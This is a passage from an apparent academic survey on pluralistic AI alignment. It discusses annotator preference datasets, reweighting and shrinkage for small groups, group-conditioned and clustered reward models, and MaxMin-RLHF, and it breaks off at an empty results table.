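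To check PLURAL, Agarwal and colleagues tried to predict which of five countries each respondent came from. Their accuracy was 89% with the original survey answers and 78% with the synthetic comparisons, compared with 20% for guessing. The synthetic comparisons therefore keep much of the difference between countries. But the models that wrote the comparisons were also given each respondent's demographic profile, so some of the 78% may come from stereotypes. The researchers checked the text for stereotypes by hand and found it mostly faithful to the survey.

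### Shared questions and shared rules

PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same answers. If a religious participant and an atheist rate a model differently, they may just have asked it about different things. To partly address this, Kirk and colleagues searched for nearly identical prompts. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed across such matching prompts. In Community Alignment, some prompts have at least 10 annotators, whose preferences can be compared directly.

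Kumar and colleagues gave each set of twenty comments to the same five people. Those five are easy to compare with one another, but comparing people across sets is harder. Someone who calls 12 of 20 comments toxic may be stricter than a person in another set who flags 6, or may have received nastier comments. The sets are linked only by people who took part more than once. The researchers chose five ratings per comment after a pilot in which the average of five ratings was close to the average of ten for 78% of comments. That is a reasonable test for estimating an average, but it doesn't show that five ratings can reveal a split between groups.

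Kennedy and colleagues designed their data so that annotators can be compared even if they never saw the same comment. Their model gives the odds that an annotator chooses rating *k* over the next lower one as

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}}=\theta-\delta-\alpha-\tau_k$$

Here $\theta$ is how hateful the comment is, $\delta$ and $\tau_k$ describe the question and the rating, and $\alpha$ is the annotator's tendency to give lower ratings. Raising $\alpha$ by 1 multiplies the odds by 0.37. If one set of annotators shared no comments with anyone else, raising $\alpha$ for all of them and $\theta$ for all their comments by the same amount would leave every prediction unchanged. To prevent this, each annotator rated six comments from a reference set and 20 others, arranged so that the whole pool formed one connected network. According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), the reference set has 70 comments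 with more than 200 ratings each.

With this design, the researchers could estimate each annotator's $\alpha$ accurately. But a single number can't describe someone who reacts strongly to insults against one group and tolerates the same insults against another. To measure that difference, each annotator would have to label many comments about each group.

Citizen consultations can differ greatly in how much participants overlap in the proposals they vote on. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) includes a European consultation with 892,000 votes from 54,000 participants, an average of about 17 each, so two participants may have few proposals in common. In a German consultation from the same collection, participants cast more than half of all possible votes.

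How to interpret disagreement between raters depends partly on the instructions they were given. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave PRISM participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer. DICES raters had to say whether a conversation incited hatred or contained misinformation, among other things, and could answer "Unsure". Under such rules, raters may disagree because they hold different values or only because they read the rules differently, and they may agree only because they are applying the same rule. People's own opinions are better for learning value systems, although they also reflect other influences. In PRISM, longer answers scored higher and refusals lower, though such features explained only about 6% of the variation in scores.

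The datasets also differ in how much they record about each person. DICES records gender, ethnicity and age group. Kumar and colleagues also recorded religion, politics, parenthood and experience of online harassment. PRISM has the most detailed profiles, which include participants' descriptions of their values in their own words and ratings of how much they care about qualities such as factuality and creativity.

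### When all the answers express similar values

A dataset can have plenty of annotators and still hide their differences, because people can only choose among the answers in front of them. If $w_k$ is a person's weight on value *k* and $g_k$ is an option's score on that value, the lead of option A over option B is

$$r_A-r_B=\sum_k w_k\left(g_k(A)-g_k(B)\right)$$

When A and B score the same on a value, its term is zero, and the choice says nothing directly about its weight.

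A small difference between the options is nearly as uninformative as no difference. Suppose the two groups from the earlier train example, with weights of 0.7 and 0.2 on speed, choose between two trains that cost the same and score 0.6 and 0.5 on speed. The first group chooses the faster train 51.7% of the time and the second 50.5%. A standard test would need about 25,000 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. With the original trains, about 170 answers from each group would be enough.

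Zhang and colleagues found this problem in chatbot answers. They first surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the five Community Alignment countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked from four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was a language model's default answer. The analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

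People's choices varied widely along both dimensions in every country. The English answers of 21 language models fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, in a region that contained only 41% of people's scores. People's scores had a single peak near the balanced position, so these data show no separate groups, which fits the earlier doubt about whether natural clusters exist.

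Datasets usually obtain their candidate answers by sampling a model several times independently. On average, only 15% of sets of four such answers included one expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model for all four answers at once, with the instruction that they "represent diverse values", and the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely.

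To test whether this affects learning, the researchers prepared three sets of candidate answers to PRISM's prompts: independent answers from one model, the original answers from 21 models, and answers from one model given a one-sentence instruction to vary them. A separate language model acted as the annotator and always picked the answer it judged closest to a chosen value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two sets beat their starting versions on that value only about half the time, close to chance. Models fine-tuned on the varied answers won around 70–90% of the time.

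Because the annotator was simulated, its preferences were known, so the failure can't come from people who had no preference. However, the experiment didn't recover any real person's values, and the same model labelled the training data and graded the results. The instruction also produces only the variety that the model associates with "diverse values". If the answers never differ in their attitude to animals, for example, people who disagree about animals will still look alike in the data. Community Alignment uses three varied answers and one default answer at the start of each conversation.

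PRISM shows some differences between groups. For example, the model Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall. But rankings based on small samples are noisy, and a model can be popular for its style rather than the values it expresses.

### People who are missing or thinly sampled

PRISM's participants come from many countries, but they all speak English and found the study through a crowdwork platform. Agarwal and colleagues note that over 65% of them are white and more than 40% are from the United States or the United Kingdom. The toxicity and hate-speech datasets relied on American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

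Kirk and colleagues tested how much the choice of participants matters. They drew random samples of participants, selected the model that each sample rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other people. Smaller samples were more likely to select a worse model. In the American data, samples of 100 white participants appeared to choose better for the population on average than representative samples of the same size, but their choices left non-white participants worse off.

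*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a small language model trained on PRISM and on the English part of Community Alignment. On both datasets, the model tended to separate preferred from rejected answers less clearly for education groups with little data. The overall average hid this because those groups contributed few comparisons. Each test set had only 425 comparisons, so the size of the gap for the smallest groups is uncertain.

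Reweighting can correct a known imbalance. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the share of a population that gives answer *y* to question *x* as

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_g w_g\,P(y\mid x,g)$$

where the groups *g* don't overlap and $w_g$ is each group's share of the population. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population but only 50 of 1,000 annotators. Each member then counts four times and everyone else about 0.84 times. This costs precision. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum_i a_i)^2/\sum_i a_i^2$, where $a_i$ is annotator *i*'s weight, the 1,000 people provide about as much information as 680 unweighted ones. The estimate for the small group still rests on 50 people, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on an evenly split question.

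Reweighting also assumes that a group's annotators resemble its other members. If the only rural Indians in a dataset are English-speaking crowdworkers, counting them four times amplifies the views of crowdworkers. Reweighting cannot represent a group that has no annotators. When a method learns a separate value system for each group, population weights mainly affect what it estimates from everyone together, such as a shared grounding.

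A model can predict a whole population's answers correctly while being wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups that choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two figures still predicts the population's 50% exactly. Checking each group separately requires enough people in it, and the numbers fall quickly as groups become narrower. PLURAL's 100 respondents per country were matched on sex, four age bands and three levels of education, which leaves about four people for each combination. DICES was meant to have 10 raters in each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, but ended up with fewer than eight on average. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* leaves out groups of fewer than 25 people because their statistics would be unreliable.

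### Choosing whom to ask next

With a fixed budget, researchers can direct new questions to the people whose answers are hardest to predict. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, published in October, add a concern for fairness to this idea. In their set-up, a language model predicts everyone's choices from personal profiles, and a limited number of real answers replace some of the predictions. A person's utility *U* is 1 minus the average squared error over their questions, with no error where they answered themselves. The benefit of asking person *i* question *j* is approximately

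$$\Delta_{ij}\approx\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\,w_i\,(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

In this formula, $s_{ij}$ is the error that a real answer is expected to remove, *M* is the number of questions, and $w_i$ is the priority that the application gives person *i*. The last factor is larger for people whom the predictions currently serve badly, and lowering $\rho$ widens the difference. With one of the paper's settings, $\rho=-5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, this factor is about four times as large for someone with a utility of 0.6 as for someone with 0.9. The method asks the question with the largest benefit, updates the utility of the person who answered, and repeats.

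In an experiment with synthetic personas, Ding and colleagues gave double weight to a target group of 10% of the personas and used the true answers to 20% of the comparisons. This closed 75–86% of the gap in predicting preferences between a model trained only on AI-generated answers and one trained only on true answers. However, the researchers already had all the personas' answers. They used real survey data only to test the selection of questions.

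A harder problem is that nobody knows the prediction errors before asking people, so the method estimates them with the help of three other language models. If all the models give someone a 90% chance of preferring answer A, the estimated error is 0.09. But if the person's true chance is only 10%, the real error is 0.73, and the method is likely to skip a person it should ask. This mistake seems most likely for people whose views are rare in the text that all the models learned from.

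The method also chooses only among people who already have a profile in the pool, so anyone else has to be recruited first. Xu and colleagues recommend the standard survey practice of defining the target population first, setting quotas for its groups and recruiting through several channels. Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate country studies with quotas so that the countries with the most crowdworkers wouldn't dominate.

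### Privacy, consent and reporting

Anyone who identifies the person behind a persistent identifier can see all of that person's answers. PRISM replaces names with pseudonyms, but its participants discussed religion, abortion and relationships, and their profiles include age, marital status, religion and country of birth. Two genders, five age bands, four education levels, five marital statuses and five religions alone make 1,000 combinations, so many people in a dataset of 1,500 would have a unique one. In Orlikowski and colleagues' predictions, attributes helped most for annotators with a unique combination, who are also the easiest to recognise.

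Kirk and colleagues obtained informed consent and searched the text for identifying details. They prohibit users of the data from identifying participants, but acknowledge that risks remain. DICES raters consented to the collection of detailed demographics and could choose "Prefer not to answer". Kumar and colleagues also let people decline every demographic question. Letting people decline protects individuals, but if people from vulnerable groups decline more often, those groups become even harder to study. Broad categories, like the three age groups in DICES, make people harder to identify but provide less detail.

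Consent is less clear when others reuse the data. The people whose answers PLURAL uses took a social survey between 2017 and 2022, and probably few of them expected language models to write dilemmas based on their answers. People who agree to rate chatbots may also not expect researchers to infer how much they care about tradition or security.

Most developers avoid these problems by releasing little about their annotators. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that developers virtually stopped describing annotators' backgrounds or training in reports on major models after 2022. Zhang and colleagues list an older, widely used public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness with 169,352 comparisons from only 115 annotators. Each annotator made nearly 1,500 comparisons on average, far more than in any dataset in the table, but the release doesn't show who made which comparison. Privacy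 can justify withholding individual records but is a weak reason to withhold totals. Developers could publish the instructions annotators received and the number of annotators from each country and broad age group with little risk to anyone.

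## Learning when the groups are given in advance

When a dataset records each annotator's group, a method can learn a value system for every group without first discovering the groups. The main design choice is how much each group's model should rely on other groups' answers. Estimates for small groups are unreliable if the model relies on those answers too little, but they resemble the majority's values if it relies on them too much.

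### A separate model for each group

The simplest design fits one reward model per group, using only that group's comparisons:

$$\hat r_g=\arg\min_r\sum_{n\in D_g}L_n(r)$$

Here $D_g$ is the set of comparisons from group *g*, and $L_n(r)$ is the cross-entropy loss of reward model *r* on comparison *n*. The groups' reward models share nothing, except perhaps the pretrained language model they start from. The majority's answers therefore can't distort a minority's ranking, which is useful if the groups disagree about a lot and each has plenty of data.

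Small groups usually have little data. If 14 of a group's 20 answers favour an option, true support could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%. Each group's model also has to relearn what everyone agrees on, such as that an answer should address the question. Someone who is both a nurse and a parent belongs to two groups, whose models may rank the options differently. Fitting a model for each combination of groups would give that person a single ranking, but it would leave even less data for each model.

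### One model that takes the group as an input

Alternatively, a single model can score an option *x* for any group:

$$r_g(x)=f_\theta(x,e_g)$$

All groups share the parameters $\theta$, so what the model learns about the options from one group's answers can improve its predictions for the others. The embedding $e_g$ is a list of numbers, learned in training, that represents group $g$.

The group has to affect how the model weighs an option's features. If the model only added a group's constant to each of that group's scores, the constant would cancel out of every comparison, and all groups would have the same ranking. A constant is more useful for ratings, where it can represent a group that is stricter about everything.

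This design can still neglect small groups. A group that supplies 2% of the comparisons contributes about 2% of the training loss, so treating its members like everyone else raises the total loss only slightly.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents an early model of this kind for the toxicity ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues, which run from 0 to 4. The model combines embeddings of the comment, the annotator's groups and the individual annotator. A user decides which groups fill the seats of a jury, and the model predicts each juror's rating. When moderators of online communities chose the juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

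The average error in predicting an individual's rating was 0.90 for a standard classifier, 0.81 for a version of the model given only the annotator's groups, and 0.61 for the full model. Group membership therefore accounts for at most about 31% of the improvement, since some of the first drop may have occurred because the standard classifier learned from aggregated ratings. The full model also reduced the gaps between groups. The standard classifier's error was 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators, compared with 0.62 and 0.65 for the full model. But Gordon and colleagues warn that such a model can rely too heavily on ratings from similar people and erase the views of small intersecting groups. Of the 11,262 annotators in their test set, only 54 were Hispanic, male and conservative.

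Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, describe a group by a few of its answers instead of by a label. For each training group, they randomly split the *n* recorded preferences into *m* examples and a remainder for the model to predict. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{g,m}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\log p_\theta\left(y_i^g\mid x_i,\;x_{1:m},\,y_{1:m}^g\right)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ represents a survey question together with one possible answer, and $y_i^g$ is the share of group *g* that chose that answer. Because training covers many groups, the model learns to infer a group's other opinions from a few known ones. It can then do the same for a group it has never seen, without further training.

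The researchers tested the method on 22 demographic groups in the United States and on 14 countries. It beat the best alternative by an average of 7.1% on the demographic groups and 8.4% on the countries. The alternatives included fine-tuning a separate language model for each group. The method relies on each group's actual answers, so it doesn't assume what a label such as "conservative" means. But it predicts only the share of a group that gives each answer, so disagreement between members appears as a split vote rather than as several value systems.

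### A common part with deviations

A multi-level model gives everyone a common set of preferences and then adds deviations for particular groups or people. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *From Social to Individuals*, use this version of the Bradley-Terry rule:

$$P(u\text{ prefers }i\text{ to }j)=\sigma\left((\phi_i-\phi_j)^\top(\eta+\xi_u)+\gamma_u\right)$$

The vector $\phi_i$ lists the features of option *i*, such as a film's genres. The common weights on those features are $\eta$, and $\xi_u$ is the deviation of *u*, which can be a person or a category such as an occupation. The last term, $\gamma_u$, measures a tendency to click one side of the screen. To include both levels, one can replace $\eta+\xi_u$ with

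$$\eta+\xi_{g(u)}+\zeta_u$$

where $\xi_{g(u)}$ is the deviation of the person's group and $\zeta_u$ is the person's own deviation from that group. The personal term prevents one prolific annotator from passing for a whole group.

With so many deviations, the model could fit chance patterns in the data, so Xu and colleagues start with every deviation at zero. Their algorithm keeps a running total of how strongly the data support moving each deviation away from zero, and it lets a deviation become nonzero only once its total passes a threshold. If the algorithm runs long enough, everyone gets their own ranking, so the researchers use held-out data to decide when to stop.

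A model that allows personal deviations from a common ranking was tested on 420 people's ratings of 100 films, converted into comparisons. It mispredicted about 33% of the test comparisons, against 42% for the best method with one ranking for everybody. In 8,823 comparisons of universities by 340 people, the error fell from 31% to 26%. These gains come from modelling individuals, so they don't show that modelling groups helps. In a separate analysis by occupation, farmers, artists and tradespeople deviated most from the common taste in films. However, the 21 occupations had an average of only 20 people each, so chance may partly explain which ones deviated most.

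The click term proved useful in an experiment on image quality. One annotator had chosen the left-hand image all 96 times. The researchers found that the left button was the default choice, and that some people had exploited this to finish quickly. Without the click term, a model could treat this habit as an unusual preference.

### What shrinkage does to small groups

Multi-level models pull a group's estimate towards the common one, and they pull harder when the group has few answers. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Let $p_g$ be the support for an option among a group's $n_g$ answers, and $p_0$ the rate in the society as a whole. A simple version counts the society's rate as *k* extra answers:

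$$\hat p_g=\frac{n_g\,p_g+k\,p_0}{n_g+k}$$

Suppose that 20 answers from a group show 70% support, and that the society's rate is 50% and counts as 30 answers. The group contributes 14 supporting answers and the society 15, so the estimate is 29 out of 50, or 58%. The society's influence fades as the group provides more answers:

| Answers from the group, 70% in favour | Weight on the group's own answers | Estimate |
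|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 55% |
| 20 | 40% | 58% |
| 100 | 77% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 69% |

Whether shrinkage helps depends on how unusual the group is. If the group's true rate is 55%, the raw share from 20 answers will typically be wrong by about 11 percentage points, and the shrunken estimate by about 5. If the true rate is 70%, the typical errors are about 10 points for the raw share and 13 for the shrunken estimate. Shrinkage can therefore reduce the average error over all groups while making the estimates worse for the most distinctive ones. The larger errors can easily go unnoticed, because a distinctive group with few answers looks much like an ordinary group.

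The value of *k* should therefore come from data on how much groups differ. Counting the society's rate as 30 answers makes sense if groups' true rates are typically about 9 points from 50%. If they are typically 20 points away, *k* should be about 5, which raises the estimate in the example to 66%. The calculation also treats the 20 answers as independent. If they all came from one person, they would be weak evidence about the rest of the group, and the estimate should stay closer to 50%.

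A multi-level model can also handle people who belong to several groups, by adding up the groups' deviations. Suppose support is 50% in the society, and being a woman and being a nurse each raise it to 60% on their own. Each deviation is then about 0.41 on the scale of Bradley-Terry scores. Together they come to about 0.81, which predicts 69% support among female nurses. The model has to estimate the two deviations jointly, because otherwise it may count the same difference twice if most nurses are women.

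The effect of belonging to two groups isn't always the sum of the separate effects. Female nurses, for example, might share experiences that neither other women nor male nurses have. The model can allow for this by adding a deviation for the combination and shrinking it towards zero. If 9 of 20 female nurses support the option and the predicted 69% counts as 30 answers, the estimate is about 60%, between the prediction and the 45% observed.

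Wu and Bodhwani recommend comparing coarse and fine groupings on the same questions and testing models on attribute combinations absent from the training data. These tests show whether the finer groups improve predictions or only add noise.

### How well attributes predict answers

All of these designs work best if members of a group answer similarly. Researchers have mostly tested whether they do using judgments of toxicity, politeness or sentiment rather than explicit choices between values. The results show how well attributes predict such judgments but can't establish that a shared value is the reason, since people may also differ in experience, strictness or how they read a text.

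Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, used 111,780 of the toxicity labels of Kumar and colleagues, from 5,002 annotators. Their basic model converts a comment into a list of numbers, $z(x)$, and has a separate output layer $h_u$ for each annotator. The researchers then inserted a layer $G_g$ that all members of a group share:

$$\hat y_u(x)=h_u\left(G_{g(u)}\,z(x)\right)$$

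As a control, they shuffled the annotators between groups while keeping the relative group sizes. If gender or age carries useful information, the real groups should give higher F1 scores than the shuffled ones. The table shows these scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Group and number of annotators | Personal layers only | Real groups added | Shuffled groups added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (2,450) | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
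| Men (2,116) | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Non-binary people (23) | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18–24 (489) | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Doctoral degree (51) | 61.9 | 63.8 | 63.3 |

No difference between models was statistically significant for any group, including those defined by sexual orientation. For non-binary people, the scores also varied by 6 or more points between test runs, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about them.

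The shuffled control makes the experiment a strong test of whether groups add anything to personal data, but a weaker test of whether attributes matter at all. The group layer and the personal layers are both linear, so a personal layer alone can represent anything the two could represent together, and the group layer could help only by making learning easier. The model had to learn each personal layer from about 17 training labels, which Zhang and Çöltekin argue may have prevented it from learning much about anyone. The experiment also tested one attribute at a time, and Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that such groups may be too coarse.

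In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) learned about annotators from their labels instead of their attributes. Their model has two kinds of embedding. An annotator embedding is unique to each person. An annotation embedding averages the embeddings of the labels that a person gave to other texts, so it mostly reflects how often they use each label. The model adds one or both to its representation of the text, with weights that depend on the text.

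Using the two embeddings together raised the accuracy of the language model BERT from 47% to 65% on data where 1,481 people judged the sentiment of tweets. For emotions, accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with the annotator embedding, whether used alone or with the other one. For judgments of which text is funnier, the annotator embedding alone raised accuracy from 54% to 58%. The large gain on sentiment may partly reflect people's habits, such as avoiding the extreme labels, rather than their values.

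The embeddings didn't help with people not in the training data. Accuracy on sentiment fell from 44% to between 37% and 41%, and on the other tasks it mostly stayed the same or fell slightly. When Deng and colleagues sorted the annotation embeddings for sentiment into five clusters, the most common demographic features differed between clusters. This suggests some link between demographic features and labelling, but it doesn't measure how accurately those features could predict a person's answers.

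In the 2025 experiments with Llama 3 described earlier, Orlikowski and colleagues found that identifiers improved predictions more than attributes did. Attributes helped mainly with people who had a unique profile. If the model had learned how age or education relates to judgments, it should also have improved for people with common profiles, but it showed no consistent gain for them. Identifiers also brought the predicted spread of ratings closer to the real one, mainly for texts on which annotators disagreed.

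Other experiments have had mixed results. Orlikowski and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which attributes improved predictions, but identifiers gave worse results than the text alone. This may be partly because of how the model receives the identifier. Deng and colleagues found that writing the identifier in front of the text lowered BERT's accuracy on sentiment in a collection of tweets from 47% to 39%, but a very similar method helped Llama 3 on the same collection. So when identifiers or attributes don't improve predictions, the cause may be the model.

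### Learned representations of attributes

Zhang and Çöltekin tried to make better use of annotators' attributes by learning how to represent whole combinations of them. Their model takes a list of zeros and ones that records an annotator's education, ideology, age and other attributes, and converts it into an embedding. Contrastive learning pulls together the embeddings of people who gave the same text the same label, and pushes apart those of people who disagreed. The model combines the embedding with the text to predict the annotator's label, and training minimises the sum of the prediction loss and the contrastive loss.

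The contrastive part helped somewhat. Without it, the F1 score fell from 0.725 to 0.681 on hate speech and from 0.645 to 0.634 on toxicity. The overall benefit of attributes is harder to judge because it depends heavily on the text encoder, the pretrained model that turns a text into numbers:

| Text encoder | Hate speech: text only | Hate speech: with attributes | Toxicity: text only | Toxicity: with attributes |
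|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

The main results use Sentence-BERT, where the gain is very large. With the other two encoders, the gain on hate speech is about 0.01, which is smaller than the variation between training runs. The text-only score of 0.415 is suspiciously low, since a model that labeled every text hateful would score about 0.60. On toxicity, a model that labeled every text toxic would score about 0.62, not far below the best result of 0.645.

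The text-only model also learned from majority labels, while the models with attributes learned from individual labels. A fairer comparison would train all of them on individual labels. The results are compatible with a modest benefit from rich attributes, particularly on toxicity, but some of that benefit may come from the models recognising individuals, for the reason given earlier.

The researchers also examined which attributes annotators with similar embeddings have in common. For each annotator, they found the 50 others with the nearest embeddings and compared the share who had the same attribute with the share expected by chance. On hate speech, the ratio was 2.6 for education and political ideology, 1.6 for gender and 1.2 for race. They conclude that attributes such as education and ideology are strongly associated with differences in perspective.

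The ratios don't fully support this conclusion. The embeddings are computed from the attributes, so people with the same education would tend to be close together even if education had no effect on their labels. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels would show how much of the ratio comes from the labels. The ratios also have different maximums. Two random annotators have the same race 69% of the time, so the ratio for race can't exceed about 1.5, while the maximum for education is about 4.1. Education could therefore rank above race just because annotators are spread more evenly across its categories.

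### Real group differences and stereotypes

Groups can differ in how they answer even when knowing an annotator's group does little to help predict a single answer. Suppose two equally large groups judge the same kind of comment, and members of one call it toxic 60% of the time and members of the other 50%. Without knowing an annotator's group, the best guess is always "toxic", which is right 55% of the time. Knowing the group doesn't improve accuracy, because the best guess is right 60% of the time for one group and 50% for the other, which averages 55%.

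Group membership explains only about 1% of the variance in these answers. Yet with 1,000 independent answers from each group, the 10-point gap would be more than four times its standard error. A gap that size could matter a lot to a platform that must choose rules for a community mostly from one group. So the failure to predict individuals doesn't refute the many reports of average differences.

Orlikowski and colleagues make the same distinction. Their title refers to the ecological fallacy, which is treating a fact about a group's average as a fact about each member. They cite research in which annotators from some groups, such as LGBTQ people, tended to find attacks on their own group more toxic, and a study of four tasks that found no significant differences between men and women. Annotators' attributes may therefore be more informative when the texts are about their groups than in a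 general sample of online comments.

The reply supports using attributes to estimate and compare averages, or to make a first guess about someone who hasn't answered any questions, but it doesn't justify assigning a value system to a person because of their age or race when their own answers are available.

A model can also exaggerate a real difference. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring whether telling a model about a group brings its predictions closer to what the group's members actually answered:

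$$I_g=d(q,a_g)-d(q_g,a_g)$$

Here $I_g$ is the improvement for group *g*, $a_g$ is the distribution of the group's real answers, $q$ is the model's prediction without the group label, $q_g$ is its prediction with the label, and *d* is a distance between distributions. Suppose 60% of a group supports a proposal, and a model predicts 50% without the label and 85% with it. Let *d* be the gap between predicted and real support. The label moves the prediction in the right direction but too far, so *d* grows from 0.10 to 0.25 and $I_g$ is −0.15.

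Questions on which the groups agree provide another check. If 70% of each group supports a proposal, a model that predicts 80% for one and 60% for the other is predicting a difference that doesn't exist. A test that includes only divisive questions would miss this error and could favor models that exaggerate differences. Shuffling the group labels, as in the 2023 toxicity experiment, shows whether a difference could have arisen by chance. Testing on new people shows whether the difference extends beyond the annotators in the training data.

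An accurate group average can still mislead if it hides stable disagreement among members. Linking each person's answers, or asking the same questions again, can reveal this disagreement. If people differ much more within the given groups than between them, one value system per group will describe many members poorly, and it makes more sense to infer groups from the answers.

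## Finding groups from the pattern of each annotator's answers

When annotators within the given groups disagree a lot, a method can instead group annotators who answer alike. Sorting people into groups requires a model of what each group prefers, but fitting those models requires knowing who belongs to which group. Expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical algorithm, starts from a guess at the models, then alternates between sorting people into groups and refitting the models.

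### Sorting annotators and refitting the models

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Start with *K* reward models that differ from one another.
2. Assign each annotator to the model that best explains all of their answers.
3. Refit each model to the comparisons of its own annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody changes cluster.

To compare the models in step 2, the algorithm multiplies the probabilities that a model gives to each of the annotator's answers:

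$$q_{uk}=\prod_{n\in D_u}p_k(y_n)$$

Here $D_u$ is the set of comparisons that annotator *u* made, $y_n$ is the answer to comparison *n*, and $p_k(y_n)$ is the chance of that answer under model *k*. Statisticians call the product $q_{uk}$ the likelihood.

Suppose passengers choose between a fast, expensive train (A) and a slow, cheap one (B) on three routes. A "speed" model gives A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and a "thrift" model gives it 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. One passenger answers A, A, B. The likelihood of these answers is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288 under the speed model and 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024 under the thrift model, so this passenger joins the speed cluster. Both models give the same probabilities on the third route, so that answer doesn't affect the ratio of the likelihoods, which is 12 to 1.

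The algorithm needs a record of which answers came from the same person. If it assigned each answer to a model separately, every A on the first route would go to the speed model and every B to the thrift model. After refitting, the speed model would predict A on that route with certainty and the thrift model would predict B, whatever the passengers actually preferred.

Putting each annotator wholly in one cluster is called hard assignment. Probabilistic assignment, which the algorithm of Chidambaram and colleagues uses, instead gives annotator *u* a chance of belonging to each cluster:

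$$\gamma_{uk}=\frac{\omega_k\,q_{uk}}{\sum_l \omega_l\,q_{ul}}$$

where $\omega_k$ is the cluster's share of the population. If the clusters are equally large, the passenger in the example has a 92% chance of belonging to the speed cluster. Refitting then counts this passenger's answers with a weight of 0.92 in the speed model and 0.08 in the thrift model. If only a tenth of passengers belong to the speed cluster, the chance falls to 57%. Hard assignment ignores this difference, and it treats someone who barely fits a cluster just like someone who fits it perfectly.

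Hard assignment can also create groups that don't exist. Suppose everyone answers three questions by tossing a fair coin, and one cluster contains the people who chose A at least twice. In that cluster, 75% of the answers to each question are A, and in the other cluster 25% are. Reassigning people using these rates leaves everyone in the same cluster, so the algorithm stops and reports two distinct groups. With probabilistic assignment, a single refit from the same starting point lowers the 75% to about 68%, and further rounds move it slowly towards 50%. Asking the same people new questions would also show that the groups aren't real, because both clusters would choose A half the time.

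### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied hard assignment to the reward models used for training language models, and later methods for learning several value systems build on this work. They first prove a lower bound on how badly a single reward model must represent a particular group *u*:

$$\lVert\phi^*-\phi_u^*\rVert\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,\bigl(1-\eta(u)\bigr)}{4D}$$

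The left-hand side is the reward mismatch, which measures the distance between $\phi^*$, the parameters that fit everyone's pooled comparisons, and $\phi_u^*$, the parameters that fit the group's own comparisons. The group supplies a share $\eta(u)$ of the feedback, and *D* is an upper limit on the size of the feature vectors that describe the options.

$\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group is. It is the distance between the preferences of group *u* and those of some reference group, minus the largest distance between the reference group and any remaining group. The bound applies only if $\epsilon$ is positive, that is, if *u* is further from the reference group than all the others are. With two groups and one comparison, $\epsilon$ is the difference between the groups' chances of choosing A.

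The mismatch grows as the group shrinks because the pooled win rate is an average weighted by group size. Suppose the group chooses A 90% of the time and everyone else chooses it 10% of the time. If the group supplies half of the answers, the pooled rate is 50%, a gap of 40 points from the group's own rate. If it supplies a tenth, the pooled rate is 18% and the gap is 72 points. In general, the gap is 80 points times $1-\eta(u)$. A small change in the parameters changes a Bradley-Terry probability only slightly, so a large gap in probabilities implies a large gap in parameters.

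The bound correctly rises as the group's share of the answers falls, but it can be far smaller than the actual mismatch. For a one-parameter reward model in which A and B have feature values of 1 and −1, the bound is 0.10 when the group supplies half of the answers and 0.18 when it supplies a tenth. The actual mismatches are about 1.10 and 1.86, roughly ten times as large. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a similar bound for a language model trained on the single reward model.

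Their algorithm follows the four steps above, and the researchers choose the number of clusters in advance. They then use the resulting reward models to train one language model with the MaxMin objective, which aims to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest reward and includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

In a small experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. A majority that supplied 80% of the preference data favoured positive reviews, and a minority favoured short ones. Training with a single reward model produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. Training with the MaxMin objective produced reviews that were both positive and short. One model could satisfy both groups because their preferences were compatible, which would not have been the case if the minority had wanted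 negative reviews.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 simulate annotators from written descriptions of their preferences. The researchers first varied the sizes of two groups and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
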